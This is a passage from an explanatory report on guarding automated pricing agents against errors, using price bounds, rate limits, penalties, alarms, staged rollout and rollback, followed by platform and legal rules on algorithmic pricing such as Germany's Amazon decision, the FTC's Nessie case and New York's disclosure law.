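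These limits rule out a one-penny price for a ¥100 product, but they still allow large changes. The price could fall to ¥80 on the first day, ¥60 on the second and ¥50 on the third, so a customer who paid full price on Monday could see it at half price on Thursday. Increases can be even steeper, because the rate limit is set in percentage points of the list price. A product can go from ¥50 to ¥70 overnight, a rise of 40%.

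Both limits also depend on the list price being right. If someone enters ¥10 instead of ¥100, the permitted range becomes ¥5 to ¥10, and the software will accept any price within it. Even with the right list price, the limits allow a product that costs the shop ¥60 to sell for ¥50.

Ma and colleagues also applied the limits during training by discarding any example that broke them. Projection is therefore a last safeguard for a model that has already learned to stay within its limits.

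The rate limit also keeps the model away from changes it can't judge well. The team tested the component that scores possible price changes by having it compare an expert's decision with an altered version. It chose the expert's decision 97.5% of the time overall, but only 91.2% when the change was 15 points or more. Changes that large are rare in the old records it learned from.

Projection can also hide a fault. If the model proposes a cut of 90 points, customers see a cut of 20, which looks like an ordinary promotion. A shop should therefore record how often its software corrects a price and by how much.

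### What Alibaba's live test measured

Ma and colleagues randomly divided about 200,000 products among several pricing systems, and each product stayed with the same system throughout. The test ran for over 60 days. These are the language model's results in the first 7 and 14 days after a product's launch, compared with the older elasticity model:

| Measure | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of sales | +11.0% | +13.2% |
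| Return on investment | +8.2% | +7.6% |
| Share of products that met their targets for both | +6.9% | +8.2% |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the system raised these figures for the products it priced. But the training rewarded nearly the same figures, with a weight of 0.8 on progress towards sales targets and 0.2 on return on investment. A side effect is by definition something the objective left out, so a test that measures only the objective can't detect it. Ma and colleagues don't report complaints, returned goods, sales below cost or how often the software had to project a price. Fourteen days is also too short to find out whether customers learn to wait for discounts.

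The team did measure price stability, and found that in the first 14 days the language model made fewer large jumps and more changes of under 4 points than the existing systems. This is reassuring about sudden swings, but small changes can also add up to a large one.

Whether a system seems to work can depend on which measure the shop uses. Over 14 days, an untrained version of the same model increased the value of sales by 4.9% but reduced the share of products that met their targets by 3.0%.

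### A misplaced decimal point

An example shows what each constraint can do about a data error. Suppose a shop buys lamps for $20 each and sells 200 − 4p of them a day at a price of p dollars. Its daily profit is (p − 20)(200 − 4p) dollars, which is highest at $35, where it sells 60 lamps and earns $900. At any other price it earns 900 − 4(p − 35)² dollars.

Then someone enters the cost as $2 instead of $20. The agent now maximises (p − 2)(200 − 4p) and picks $26. It expects to earn $2,304 a day, but the shop really earns 6 × 96 = $576. Different constraints limit the damage to different degrees:

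| Constraint | Price | True daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $26.00 | $576 |
| Floor at 140% of the recorded cost | $26.00 | $576 |
| Independent floor of $28 | $28.00 | $704 |
| Rate limit of 10% a day, day 1 | $31.50 | $851 |
| Rate limit of 10% a day, day 2 | $28.35 | $723 |
| Rate limit of 10% a day, day 3 | $26.00 | $576 |

A floor at 140% of cost would be $28 with the correct cost, but the faulty cost lowers it to $2.80, which is too low to have any effect. The floor needs a cost figure from an independent source, such as the supplier's invoice or last month's average cost, so that one mistake can't disable it. Such a floor saves the shop $128 a day when the $2 is a typing error. If the supplier really had cut its price to $2, the floor would cost the shop $16 a day by making it charge $28 instead of $26.

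The rate limit reduces the loss over three days from $972 to $550, but from the third day on the shop loses $324 a day, the same as without the limit. A rate limit therefore mainly gives an alarm more time to catch the problem, and how useful that time is depends on what the alarm monitors.

Suppose the alarm monitors sales and goes off when they exceed the expected number by three standard deviations. If orders arrive at random throughout the day, the jump to $26 would typically set it off after about 10 hours, when the shop has lost $135. The rate limit slows the fault down, but sales then rise so gradually that the alarm takes about 38 hours to go off, and the shop loses $149.

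An alarm that monitors the agent's proposals avoids this problem. The agent proposes a 26% price cut on the first day, and the software can report that immediately, even if it publishes only a 10% cut. If an employee then corrects the cost by the end of the day, the shop loses $49.

The software could also reject the proposal and keep the price at $35, in which case the error would cost nothing. But if the supplier really does double its price to $40, the best price for the lamp is $45. Projection would then raise the price to $38.50 and the shop would lose $69 that day, compared with $300 if it kept the price at $35. So projection works better than rejection only when the proposed change is justified. The decimal error leads to a 26% cut and the supplier's increase to a 29% rise, which are too close in size to tell which change is justified, so somebody has to check the cost.

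### Penalties for changing prices

Instead of forbidding large changes, a shop can make them count against the agent. Santha Kumari Amma (2025), in *Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing*, subtracts a penalty from each day's profit:

reward = profit − λ × |today's price − yesterday's price| / yesterday's price,

added up over all products. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is.

In the lamp example, the agent with the faulty cost figure predicts that the first dollar off the $35 price will add about $72 to daily profit. The penalty for that dollar is λ/35, so the agent keeps the price at $35 only if λ is at least 72 × 35 = 2,520. With λ = 1,000, it lowers the price to $29.57, and the shop earns $782.

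A penalty that prevents the error entirely is too strong for ordinary business. If the supplier's price really doubles to $40, an agent with λ = 2,520 raises the lamp's price only to $36, and the shop loses $224 a day. With λ = 1,000, the agent raises it to $41.43 and the shop makes $49 a day, about half of the $100 it could earn at the best price.

These figures apply to an agent that considers only one day's profit. An agent that plans 30 days ahead incurs the penalty once but counts the extra profit 30 times, so λ would have to be roughly 30 times as large for the same effect. A shop that changes its agent's planning horizon also has to adjust λ.

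This kind of penalty would be a reasonable way to discourage repeated price cycles, but it does less to discourage sudden jumps. The paper also gives a version that uses the change in the logarithm of the price. In that version, a fall from $35 to $26 incurs the same penalty in one jump as in ten small steps, and the total penalty doubles if the price then returns to $35. To discourage sudden jumps, a shop could square each change, which penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total.

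The evidence for penalties is weak. Santha Kumari Amma simulated a shop with 60 products, using sales records from 2011 to predict demand. Each product had its own pricing agent, and the agents trained together using a method called MAPPO. In one version, each agent also received information about products that customers often bought with its own. That version earned more in 10 of 15 runs and usually changed prices less. If the two versions were equally good, it would still earn more in at least 10 runs about 15% of the time. The paper announces a comparison of different values of λ but gives no results, so the smoother prices aren't evidence that the penalty works.

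The same author's later simulation, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Santha Kumari Amma, 2026), measured price swings among three rival sellers but did not penalise the swings. Each seller had to keep its price within 30% of a reference price. If the reference is $100, a seller can still raise its price from $70 to $130 in a single month.

### Limits on how many prices go up or down

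Bounds and penalties apply to one product at a time, so they can miss a moderate error that affects thousands of products. Retailers could copy a constraint that one system for airline seat upgrades places on its whole set of prices. The system, described in *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026), writes at most 50 pricing rules per market, which staff can read and change. A rule might set the first-class upgrade on a certain route at $650 for tickets bought in the last week before a weekday morning flight.

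The software applies the new rules to past bookings and counts how many would have had a lower price than before. That share has to stay within a set range:

minimum ≤ bookings with a lower price / all bookings ≤ maximum.

A similar limit applies to price increases. Suppose a set of rules must lower the price for 40–60% of past bookings. One that lowers it for 550 of 1,000 is acceptable. If a faulty data file led the software to propose cutting nearly every price by 10%, each cut might be within its own price bound, but the share of prices cut would be close to 100%, so the software would have to choose different rules.

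This limit is weak because it counts price changes without measuring their size. In the airline's trial, the software recommended more cuts than increases, yet revenue per upgrade sold rose by 16.4%. The software raised prices for groups of travellers who often bought upgrades and lowered them for groups who seldom did. Buyers can therefore pay more even when most prices fall.

Drissi and colleagues also dealt with bad demand estimates directly. Where past prices had varied little, their model sometimes predicted that a higher price would increase sales, the same mistake as in the grocery study with positive elasticities. With advice from the airline's analysts, they adjusted the demand curve to fit a plausible range of elasticities before the software chose any prices. They also required the predicted share of customers buying an upgrade on each route to stay close to its historical level.

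### Learning from old records before going live

To avoid costly experiments on live customers, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent on records of past pricing decisions before it set any real prices. The records were from Tmall, Alibaba's marketplace for established brands and retailers. Some of the decisions came from pricing specialists and others from fixed rules.

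The live trial began in July 2018 and covered thousands of products over several months. Liu and colleagues report that the agent did significantly better than human specialists. It could change each price once a day. The researchers chose this interval with pricing managers because rapid changes could damage customers' trust.

They rewarded the agent for revenue per visitor, or for an increase in it, instead of total revenue. This reduces the distortion from changes in exposure.

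The agent's price bounds for each product were that product's lowest and highest prices over a past period. Such bounds don't depend on cost data, so a misplaced decimal in the cost file can't change them. But if a fault caused a product to sell for a penny during that period, its lower bound becomes a penny and the agent may charge that price again. A shop that uses this method has to remove known errors from its price history.

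Old records also contain little information about prices that nobody tried, and estimates for those prices can be far too high. An agent that always picks the price with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that was overestimated. Suppose ten prices would each earn $900 a day, and the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the ten estimates will be about $1,054 on average, which is $154 a day more than the chosen price would earn.

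Ma and colleagues reduced this problem by training two estimators and using the lower of the two values for each price. They also included less successful decisions in the training data. About 60% of the records came from products that had sold especially well compared with similar ones, and 40% from a wider mix.

An agent that stays close to past prices improves slowly at first. In the airline trial, revenue per booking rose only 0.5% in the first six weeks, because past prices had varied too little to show how customers would react to different ones. The team gradually introduced new prices and retrained the model every week, and the gain averaged 8.9% over the next eleven weeks.

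### Alarms and the people who answer them

A price bound catches only prices outside a fixed range, whereas an alarm can flag anything unusual. *Anomaly Detection for an E-commerce Pricing System* (Ramakrishnan, Shaabani and colleagues, 2019) describes the alarm for Walmart's online shop, where an algorithm prices tens of millions of products. The algorithm uses tens of millions of cost and marketplace figures every day. Walmart doesn't control all of the sources, and many contain errors. If a download code for a computer game is mispriced, for example, the company can lose a lot of money within minutes and has no way to recover it.

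The simplest alarm goes off when a price is several standard deviations from its past average. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that this causes many false alarms, because online prices fluctuate a lot. It could also miss the error in the lamp example. If the lamp's price has a standard deviation of $4, a price of $26 is only 2.25 standard deviations below $35.

Walmart's basic model compares each price with the product's cost instead. It takes the logarithm of several ratios, such as price to cost, and adds up how far each is from normal:

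score = Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where xᵢ is the logarithm of one ratio, μᵢ its usual value and σᵢ its standard deviation. For the lamp, the usual value is ln(35/20) = 0.56. With the faulty cost it is ln(26/2) = 2.56. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the difference is 8 standard deviations and adds 64 to the score. A deliberate sale at $26 with the correct cost would add only 1.4.

The scores can also help reviewers find the cause. The model compares the cost with several figures, including the current price and the average past price. If all the ratios look wrong, the error is most likely in the cost. If only the ratio with the current price looks wrong, that price is probably wrong.

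More complex models were much more accurate, and Walmart used the best of them to check products in large batches. It used the less accurate basic model for real-time price updates because speed mattered more, although that check had the best chance of stopping an error before customers ordered.

At first, Walmart had too few confirmed errors to train a model on them, so its models learned what normal prices look like. Reviewers then examined the products that the models flagged, and their decisions became training data for models that performed better. But if reviewers see only flagged products, a type of error that the models miss will never get into the training data. A shop can avoid this by also giving reviewers a small random sample of unflagged prices.

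Even an accurate alarm can overwhelm its reviewers when errors are rare. Suppose a shop changes a million prices a day and 100 of them are wrong. An alarm that catches 90 of those errors has a recall, the share of real errors caught, of 90%. If it also goes off for one correct price in a thousand, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real errors, is only 8%. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers need 91 hours to check one day's alarms.

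Ramakrishnan and colleagues set a minimum precision, for example 80%, and choose the alarm threshold that catches the most errors while meeting it. If the shop could reach 80% and still catch 90 errors, it would have about 112 alarms a day and need 9.4 hours to check them. To do that, the model could raise a false alarm for only about one in 44,000 correct prices. If the model isn't that good, the shop has to raise the threshold and miss more errors, so high precision doesn't mean that an alarm catches most mistakes.

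Since reviewers can't check everything, Walmart ranks flagged products by how much money it could lose. For a price that may be too low, the software takes the largest gap between the current price and a reference figure, such as the average past price, and multiplies it by the number of units in stock. If Walmart has 100 lamps in stock at $26 and the average past price was $35, the possible loss is $900. For a price that may be too high, the software estimates the revenue lost from customers who don't buy.

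This ranking protects the shop better than its customers. A product priced slightly too high that still sells well does the shop no harm, so the ranking doesn't count what customers overpay. A shop that also wants to catch overcharging could add the price difference multiplied by expected sales to the calculation.

A language model could handle some of the reviews, but the supervising agent in Project Vend shared many weaknesses with the agent it supervised. The reviews would be safer if the model used data that the pricing agent doesn't, such as the supplier's invoices.

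### Releasing an agent in stages

A shop can first run a new agent in the background, hiding its prices from customers while employees compare them with the ones in use. When Alibaba's model was compared in this way with experts' past decisions, it came within 5 percentage points of the expert's choice 82.5% of the time. If that rate held for the whole catalogue, about 35,000 products a day would differ by more than 5 points. Employees could check only the largest differences.

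The next stage is a live test with a few products. *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) describes one at Tmall Supermarket, Alibaba's online grocery business. The researchers picked 390 products with low sales and let a new algorithm price 40 of them, chosen at random. On 26 of the 30 days, revenue per customer rose more for those 40 than for the other 350.

Starting with products that sell little limits the damage from a bad price, but the results may not apply to bestsellers. The 26 days are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the test compared the same 40 products with the same 350 every day. If a few of the 40 happened to become more popular that month, the new algorithm would appear to do better on most days.

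A small test is also unlikely to reveal rare faults. Suppose an agent gets one price in 10,000 badly wrong. A test of 40 products over 30 days sets 1,200 prices, one per product per day, and has about an 11% chance of including at least one such error. With 2,000 products over 14 days, the chance rises to 94%, and the shop should expect about three bad prices. If the shop released the agent for 200,000 products straight away, it would have about 20 bad prices a day. Each stage should therefore be long enough to find faults that would be intolerable at the next one.

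The airline moved in larger steps, beginning with 12 markets for a planned 12 weeks. It added five weeks when the early results were good, and then kept the system running.

### Restoring an earlier price

A shop can roll back a bad price only if it has recorded the earlier one. Ma and colleagues explain how their software keeps forbidden prices from reaching customers but don't describe how to undo a bad price within the permitted range. At a minimum, a shop needs the history of each price, the data behind every change and a switch that stops the agent. Without the switch, the agent will read the same faulty cost and set the wrong price again.

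The last good price may be more than a day old. In the lamp example with a rate limit, the price is $31.50 on the first day, $28.35 on the second and $26 on the third. If an employee notices the fault on the third day and restores the previous day's price, the lamp goes back to $28.35, which is also wrong. The employee has to find the last price from before the cost changed.

Rollback should also be exempt from the rate limit. If the software could raise the lamp's price by only 10% a day, the price would go from $26 to $28.60, $31.46 and $34.61 before reaching $35 on the fourth day. That slow return would cost about $215, roughly half of what the rate limit saved while the price was falling.

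Even a quick rollback doesn't undo every effect of a wrong price. Customers may already have ordered at that price, and rivals' repricing software may have followed it. A burst of cheap sales can also push the product up the recommendation ranking. The shop therefore has to correct its records as well as the price.

### When products compete with each other

Most of these live tests give some products a new pricing agent and compare them with products that keep the old one. This works well if the two groups don't affect each other, but in a shop they often do, because customers choose between similar products.

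Suppose a shop sells two similar lamps that cost it $20 each. At a price of $35, it sells 60 of each lamp a day, for $4,200 in sales and $1,800 in profit. An agent takes over pricing for the first lamp and cuts its price to $31.50. Daily sales of that lamp rise by 14, but ten of those extra customers would otherwise have bought the second lamp.

| | First lamp (new agent) | Second lamp (old agent) | Both |
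|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 74 | 50 | 124 |
| Value of sales | $2,331 | $1,750 | $4,081 |
| Profit | $851 | $750 | $1,601 |

The shop's total sales have fallen by 3% and its profit by 11%, but the test seems to show that the new agent increases sales by 33% and profit by 13%. When a customer switches lamps, the comparison counts the switch twice, once as a gain for the new agent and once as a loss for the old one.

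If the shop believes the test and gives both lamps to the new agent, neither lamp can take customers from the other. Each sells 64 units at $31.50, and total profit drops to $1,472.

Alibaba's test has this weakness too, because it assigned products individually, so two similar desks could have different pricing systems. Ma and colleagues checked that the groups had similar exposure, categories and price levels, but this didn't stop the groups from competing. The recommendation system could increase the bias if it gave better-selling products exposure that others would have received. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 13.2% came from other products without figures for the marketplace's total sales. If most of the extra customers would otherwise have bought outside the marketplace, the bias is small.

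The bias can also go the other way. If the new agent cuts the price of a printer in one group, sales of ink in the other group may rise, and the test will underestimate the benefit to the shop.

To avoid the problem, a shop can assign each group of competing products to one agent, so that all desk lamps get the same one, but this leaves far fewer units to compare. A catalogue of 200,000 products might contain only 4,000 such groups, so the test would have to run longer to detect the same effect. A shop can also switch all products between the old and new agents every week, but customers who stock up during a cheap week will buy less in the next.

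Comparing regions is another option, and the airline chose it after deciding that it couldn't randomly charge similar passengers different prices. Drissi and colleagues compared the 12 test markets with 30 others. A simple average of the other markets did not follow the test markets closely before the trial, so they used a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other markets. They chose weights that made the mix match test-market results from the nine weeks before the trial, then used the same mix to estimate what would have happened without the new prices.

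They estimated that the system increased upgrade revenue per booking by 6.9%, and a placebo test suggested that chance would produce such a result only about 3% of the time. The simple average would have given a higher figure. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the reported gains of 0.5% for the first six weeks and 8.9% for the next eleven give a weekly average of 5.9%, not 6.9%.

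## Rules imposed from outside: platforms, regulators and statutes

A seller on a marketplace may have to keep within the platform's price limits as well as its own. Amazon automatically checks independent sellers' prices and hides or removes offers it considers too expensive. On 5 February 2026 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, banned these checks in their existing form. The checks were meant to stop excessive prices, but the authority concluded that they harmed sellers and weakened competition from other online shops.

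### Amazon's three price checks

Amazon's German site takes about 60% of the country's online retail sales, according to the German competition authority's press release, *Bundeskartellamt untersagt Amazon die Anwendung von sogenannten Preiskontrollmechanismen* (2026). Independent sellers supply about 60% of the goods sold there. They set their own prices and bear the losses if goods don't sell. Amazon sells the rest itself, so it competes with the sellers whose prices it checks.

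Amazon calculates a price cap for each offer from current and earlier prices on its own site and at other shops, using statistical models and machine learning. The caps change often. Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited* sets out three checks:

| Amazon's label | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing error | Price far above the cap | Amazon removes the offer |
| Price too high | Price above the cap | The offer can't be the featured offer |
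| Uncompetitive price | Price with shipping above the lowest price at an outside shop | The offer can't be the featured offer |

According to a preliminary assessment by the Bundeskartellamt (2025), the second and third checks could also push an offer down the search results and exclude it from advertising. If every seller's price was above the cap, the product might have no featured offer. Most sales go through the featured offer, so a seller who lost it could lose most of its customers even if it had broken no law.

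Affected sellers received a message asking them to change the price. Under the third check, the message also suggested a competitive price. In its terms, Amazon mentioned that offers could lose visibility but did not explain how it set the caps.

Keeping prices below a moving cap by hand would be very hard. Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet* cites a seller with 44,000 products that makes almost a million price changes a day in Germany, or nearly one an hour for each product. When the caps depend partly on prices like these, a seller can breach a cap without changing its own prices.

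### Why the authority objected

One objection is that sellers may be unable to cover their costs. Suppose a seller buys a coffee machine for €70 and spends €10 on storage and delivery. Amazon's commission is commonly around 15%, so the seller makes €5 at a price of €100 and breaks even at €94.12. If an outside shop then offers the machine for €90, the seller must either match the price and lose €3.50 per machine or lose the featured offer.

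The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, suggested that Amazon could encourage low prices by cutting its fees instead. With a 10% commission, the same seller would earn €1 per machine at €90.

The authority also objected that the third check discourages other shops from cutting prices. Suppose an outside shop pays €80 for each coffee machine and sells 100 a week at €100, for a profit of €2,000. If it cuts the price to €90 while Amazon's sellers stay at €100, it might sell 250 and earn €2,500. But if the price on Amazon falls to €90 within hours, it might sell only 120 and earn €1,200. The shop therefore leaves its price at €100, and customers of both sites pay more than they would have without the check. Brown and MacKay's model of fast and slow sellers works similarly.

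The size of this effect depends on how often outside shops would otherwise cut prices. When they would cut them anyway, perhaps to clear old stock, the check passes a lower price on to Amazon's customers. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, it is doubtful that shoppers will gain from the ban, because more expensive offers may now appear in the most prominent position. The press release contains no estimate of how the checks affected average prices, so it can't settle the disagreement.

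The authority was also concerned that Amazon could steer the price level across its whole site, including its competitors' prices, and that sellers could not predict when they would lose visibility. Publishing clearer rules would help sellers predict this but would not address the conflict of interest.

### Amazon's defence

Amazon's *How pricing mechanisms help customers find great deals and benefit selling partners* gives two examples of how Amazon responds to unusual prices. If a seller lists an €899 phone for €8.99, Amazon pauses the listing and asks the seller to check the price. If a seller raises the price of a €30 fan to €150 during a heatwave, Amazon treats this as price gouging. The Phoenix Center, a US think tank, quotes an argument that customers would be less likely to shop on Amazon without its pricing policy, which would hurt sellers too.

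Neither example is a strong argument against the German decision, though both describe useful safeguards. The phone is priced far too low, while the authority's objection concerns prices that Amazon considers too high. The fan falls under the authority's exception for price gouging. The difficult cases are ordinary ones, such as the coffee machine that costs €100 on Amazon and €90 elsewhere.

Amazon also criticises Section 19a of Germany's competition act, a special provision for large digital companies. It argues that the provision departs from traditional competition law, under which authorities assess a practice's context and effects, and that it can discourage legitimate competition. But the Bundeskartellamt found that Amazon had breached the general German and EU rules against abuse of a dominant position as well as Section 19a.

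### What Amazon may still do

Amazon may use price controls only in exceptional cases, mainly against price gouging, and must follow the authority's conditions. According to Linklaters, it may not make an offer less visible in the featured position because of price alone and must also consider factors such as stock and delivery speed. It also may not remove the featured offer entirely because every seller's price is above Amazon's cap.

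PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace* (2026) describes the information Amazon must give sellers. Its terms must explain how the price checks work, how often the caps change and what happens to an offer that exceeds one. If Amazon calculates a cap by adding a safety margin to a base price, it must state the margin. When an offer loses visibility, Amazon must give the seller the product number, the time, the price that triggered the check and the threshold.

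If the base price of a fan is €30 and the permitted margin is 100%, the cap is €60, and a seller asking €150 can see why the offer disappeared. But a seller who knows the rule can program a repricer to charge €59.99 in every heatwave. A predictable cap is fairer to sellers, but it has to be low enough to protect shoppers when sellers price just below it.

Mondaq's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon For Allegedly Influencing Prices Of Third-Party Sellers* notes that the press release doesn't define when a price becomes excessive. The $23 million biology book would exceed any sensible threshold, but a €55 fan might not.

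### The €59 million and the appeal

The authority also ordered Amazon to pay about €59 million. The payment is a disgorgement, which takes away what a company gained by breaking the law. Mondaq and Wolters Kluwer both call it a fine, but its purpose is not to punish the company. The order was the authority's first use of powers that Germany reformed in 2023.

Under those powers, the authority can presume that an infringement brought an advantage of at least 1% of the relevant turnover in Germany. PPC Land gives the exact sum as €58.8 million, which would imply a turnover of €5.88 billion if the authority used the 1% minimum. The sum covers only part of the gain, because the infringement was continuing. Bloomberg's *Amazon Told to Drop Price Policy, Pay $70 Million in Germany* (2026) describes it as an estimate of what Amazon made from the practice. The authority can use the presumption to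 make such an estimate without measuring what sellers lost or shoppers overpaid.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027 (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*). The order gave Amazon three months to propose a solution and nine months, until early November 2026, to stop the checks. PPC Land reports that these duties pause if Amazon brings summary proceedings against the order, so the checks may continue past the deadline.

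If they do end, Germany could be a good test of their effect, because the order doesn't apply in the other 26 EU countries. Researchers could compare prices for the same products on Amazon's German and French sites before and after the change. If prices rose by 3% in Germany and 2% in France, the ban might account for one percentage point. They would also need prices from other German shops because, by the authority's reasoning, those shops will compete harder once Amazon stops matching them.

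### Project Nessie

In their September 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, the FTC and 17 US states accuse the company of using an algorithm to push prices up. According to their complaint, the algorithm, called Project Nessie, predicted which of Amazon's price increases other online shops would follow, and Amazon raised those prices and kept them high after rivals had followed.

Predicting whether rivals will follow a price increase is valuable because a retailer that raises its price alone can lose profit. Suppose Amazon buys a toy for $15 and sells 1,000 a day at $20, for a daily profit of $5,000. It then raises the price to $22. If rivals stay at $20, Amazon might sell 500 a day and earn $3,500. If they follow, it might sell 900 and earn $6,300. A permanent increase would raise Amazon's expected profit only if the chance that rivals will follow is above about 54%.

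Amazon needs much less certainty that rivals will follow a price increase if it can reverse the increase. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Amazon's algorithm returned a product to its normal price if competitors did not follow. If Amazon drops a failed increase after one day, it loses $1,500. If rivals follow at once and the higher price lasts 30 days, it gains $39,000. Trying the increase is therefore profitable on average even if rivals follow only one time in 25.

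The FTC alleges that Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. In April 2018 alone, Amazon allegedly used it to price more than eight million items that customers bought for nearly $194 million. The FTC also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during its Prime Day sales and the Christmas season, when it expected more attention from the press and customers, and back on afterward.

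Amazon says the FTC grossly mischaracterises its Nessie tool. According to the company, Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, ran for a few years on a subset of products, did not work as intended and ended several years ago.

Preventing unsustainably low prices is a legitimate aim, but the same software could also raise prices that were already profitable. Evidence that it mostly did so would support the FTC's account, while evidence that it raised prices from below cost to just above it would support Amazon's. Amazon's internal records should allow a court to determine which it did.

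In 2024 federal judge John Chun allowed the FTC's claims to proceed, deciding only that the alleged conduct would break the law if proven. He later set the trial for February 2027, and no court has yet tested the $1 billion figure.

If the allegations are true, Amazon built the tool to raise prices, so its own increases were intended. The increases at other shops are closer to a side effect, because a rival that had programmed its software to match Amazon's prices may have raised its own without any employee deciding to.

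The main US law against price-fixing requires an agreement, and a shop that raises its price and waits for others to follow hasn't made one. The FTC therefore relies in this case on its power to stop unfair methods of competition, which doesn't always require an agreement. A win could give it a way to challenge some of the high prices that pricing agents reach without communicating, although Nessie's alleged purpose makes it easier to challenge than an agent that learned such behaviour by itself.

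### When rivals use the same software

Rivals can also end up charging high prices because they buy software from the same company. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), hotel guests in Las Vegas claimed that several hotels charged too much because they all licensed pricing software from Cendyn. The software recommended room rates, which the hotels could reject.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the guests in August 2025. By then they had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other to fix prices, and argued that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn together restrained competition. The court disagreed because the licences did not oblige the hotels to charge the recommended rates. The guests did not claim that the software shared confidential data between hotels.

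The decision leaves room for cases in which software does share such data. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software, which recommends rents to landlords, did so. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate current rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. This restricts the data an agent receives, as did the set-up in which Bichler and colleagues gave language models summaries of their own results. Old data makes it harder to follow a rival closely, but the restriction would achieve less in retail, because most rivals' prices are public.

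California has gone further than the Ninth Circuit. Since January 2026 its law has covered any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more businesses use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. Using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade is illegal, and so is coercing another business to adopt the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier to sue, since a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to include facts that rule out independent action.

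Neither California's law nor the RealPage settlement would apply to two shops whose separate agents learn to avoid price wars from public prices alone, as Calvano and colleagues' agents did. It is less clear whether they would apply to the German petrol stations. If neighbouring stations bought their pricing software from the same vendor, its records could show whether the software used one station's data to price another's fuel. If they bought from different vendors, an investigator would find rising margins but no agreement.

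### Notices about personalised prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires disclosure but doesn't limit prices. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price must state next to the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law took effect in November 2025 and covers prices shown to consumers in New York, wherever the business is. It exempts insurers, many financial companies and certain discounts for existing subscribers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation.

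The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued before the law took effect. It argued that the notice would make ordinary loyalty discounts look sinister and that the state was forcing shops to express a misleading opinion. In October 2025 the federal judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case because he found the notice factual. The federation appealed.

The retailers are right that the notice explains little. Suppose a bag of coffee normally costs $10, but an algorithm offers it for $8 to a customer who buys a lot of coffee and for $12 to one who rarely compares prices. Both customers see the same notice, and neither can tell whether they are getting a discount. If the shop also had to display the $10 price, the customer paying $12 could see the markup and object.

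The notice requirement also doesn't cover several practices that shoppers may dislike just as much. Random price tests like those Instacart described use no personal data, so they need no notice. The FTC's August 2026 description of personalised pricing would also exclude a purely random test. An assistant that recommends more expensive flights to wealthier people needs no notice either, because it leaves each flight's price unchanged.

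Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey passed laws on personalised pricing in 2026. Lawmakers who want to ban the practice, not just require a notice, have to decide which discounts remain legal. Retailers warn that too broad a ban would force them to withdraw coupons and loyalty offers. A ban that allows every discount may achieve nothing. Suppose a shop has an official price of $5 but charges three customers $4, $5 and $6. It can raise the official price to $6, call the two lower prices discounts, and keep charging each customer the same amount.

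A narrower exemption could protect discounts that anyone can get by meeting a published condition, such as joining a free scheme or being over 65. This would keep most traditional loyalty prices legal. It would not cover a coupon that an algorithm sends to one customer because she seems likely to switch to another shop, even though she benefits from it. Whether such a rule helps shoppers overall depends on whether the shop uses the money it saves on coupons to lower prices for everybody or keeps it.

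Investigators can find out more than a notice tells customers. In January 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked Instacart about its price tests, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking retailers, grocers and hotel companies how they use customers' data to set prices. California's privacy law lets a business use personal data only in ways that fit the purpose for which it collected them. A shop that collects an address for delivery may therefore have trouble justifying its use to set a price, even if the shop displays a notice.

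It is not yet clear whether New York's notice has changed any prices. A shop may stop personalising prices to avoid displaying it, or customers may learn to ignore it, as many people ignore cookie banners. A retailer could measure customers' reactions by showing the notice to a random half of shoppers in a state that doesn't require it. To learn how many retailers abandoned personalised pricing because of the law, researchers would instead need matched accounts in New York and a neighbouring state, some of them created before the law took effect.

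### European duties on recommenders

Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required sellers to tell customers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. The main law for recommendation agents is the Digital Services Act, which imposes stricter duties on larger platforms.

An online marketplace's terms have to explain in plain language the main factors that determine what it recommends and why those factors matter. If customers can choose between ways of ranking products, the choice has to be easy to find. Small companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict, for example, their interests. They also have to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including the spread of illegal products. The European Commission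 can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

An option without profiling stops a recommender from using a customer's apparent wealth or past purchases, but it doesn't guarantee a cheaper or more varied selection. A platform could comply by showing a best-seller list, and in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations such lists concentrated sales more than some personalised recommenders did. The law also doesn't require a marketplace to show the cheapest suitable product. A platform using Xu and colleagues' revenue-maximising recommender, which led sellers to charge more, could in principle meet the transparency rule by listing expected revenue among the main factors.

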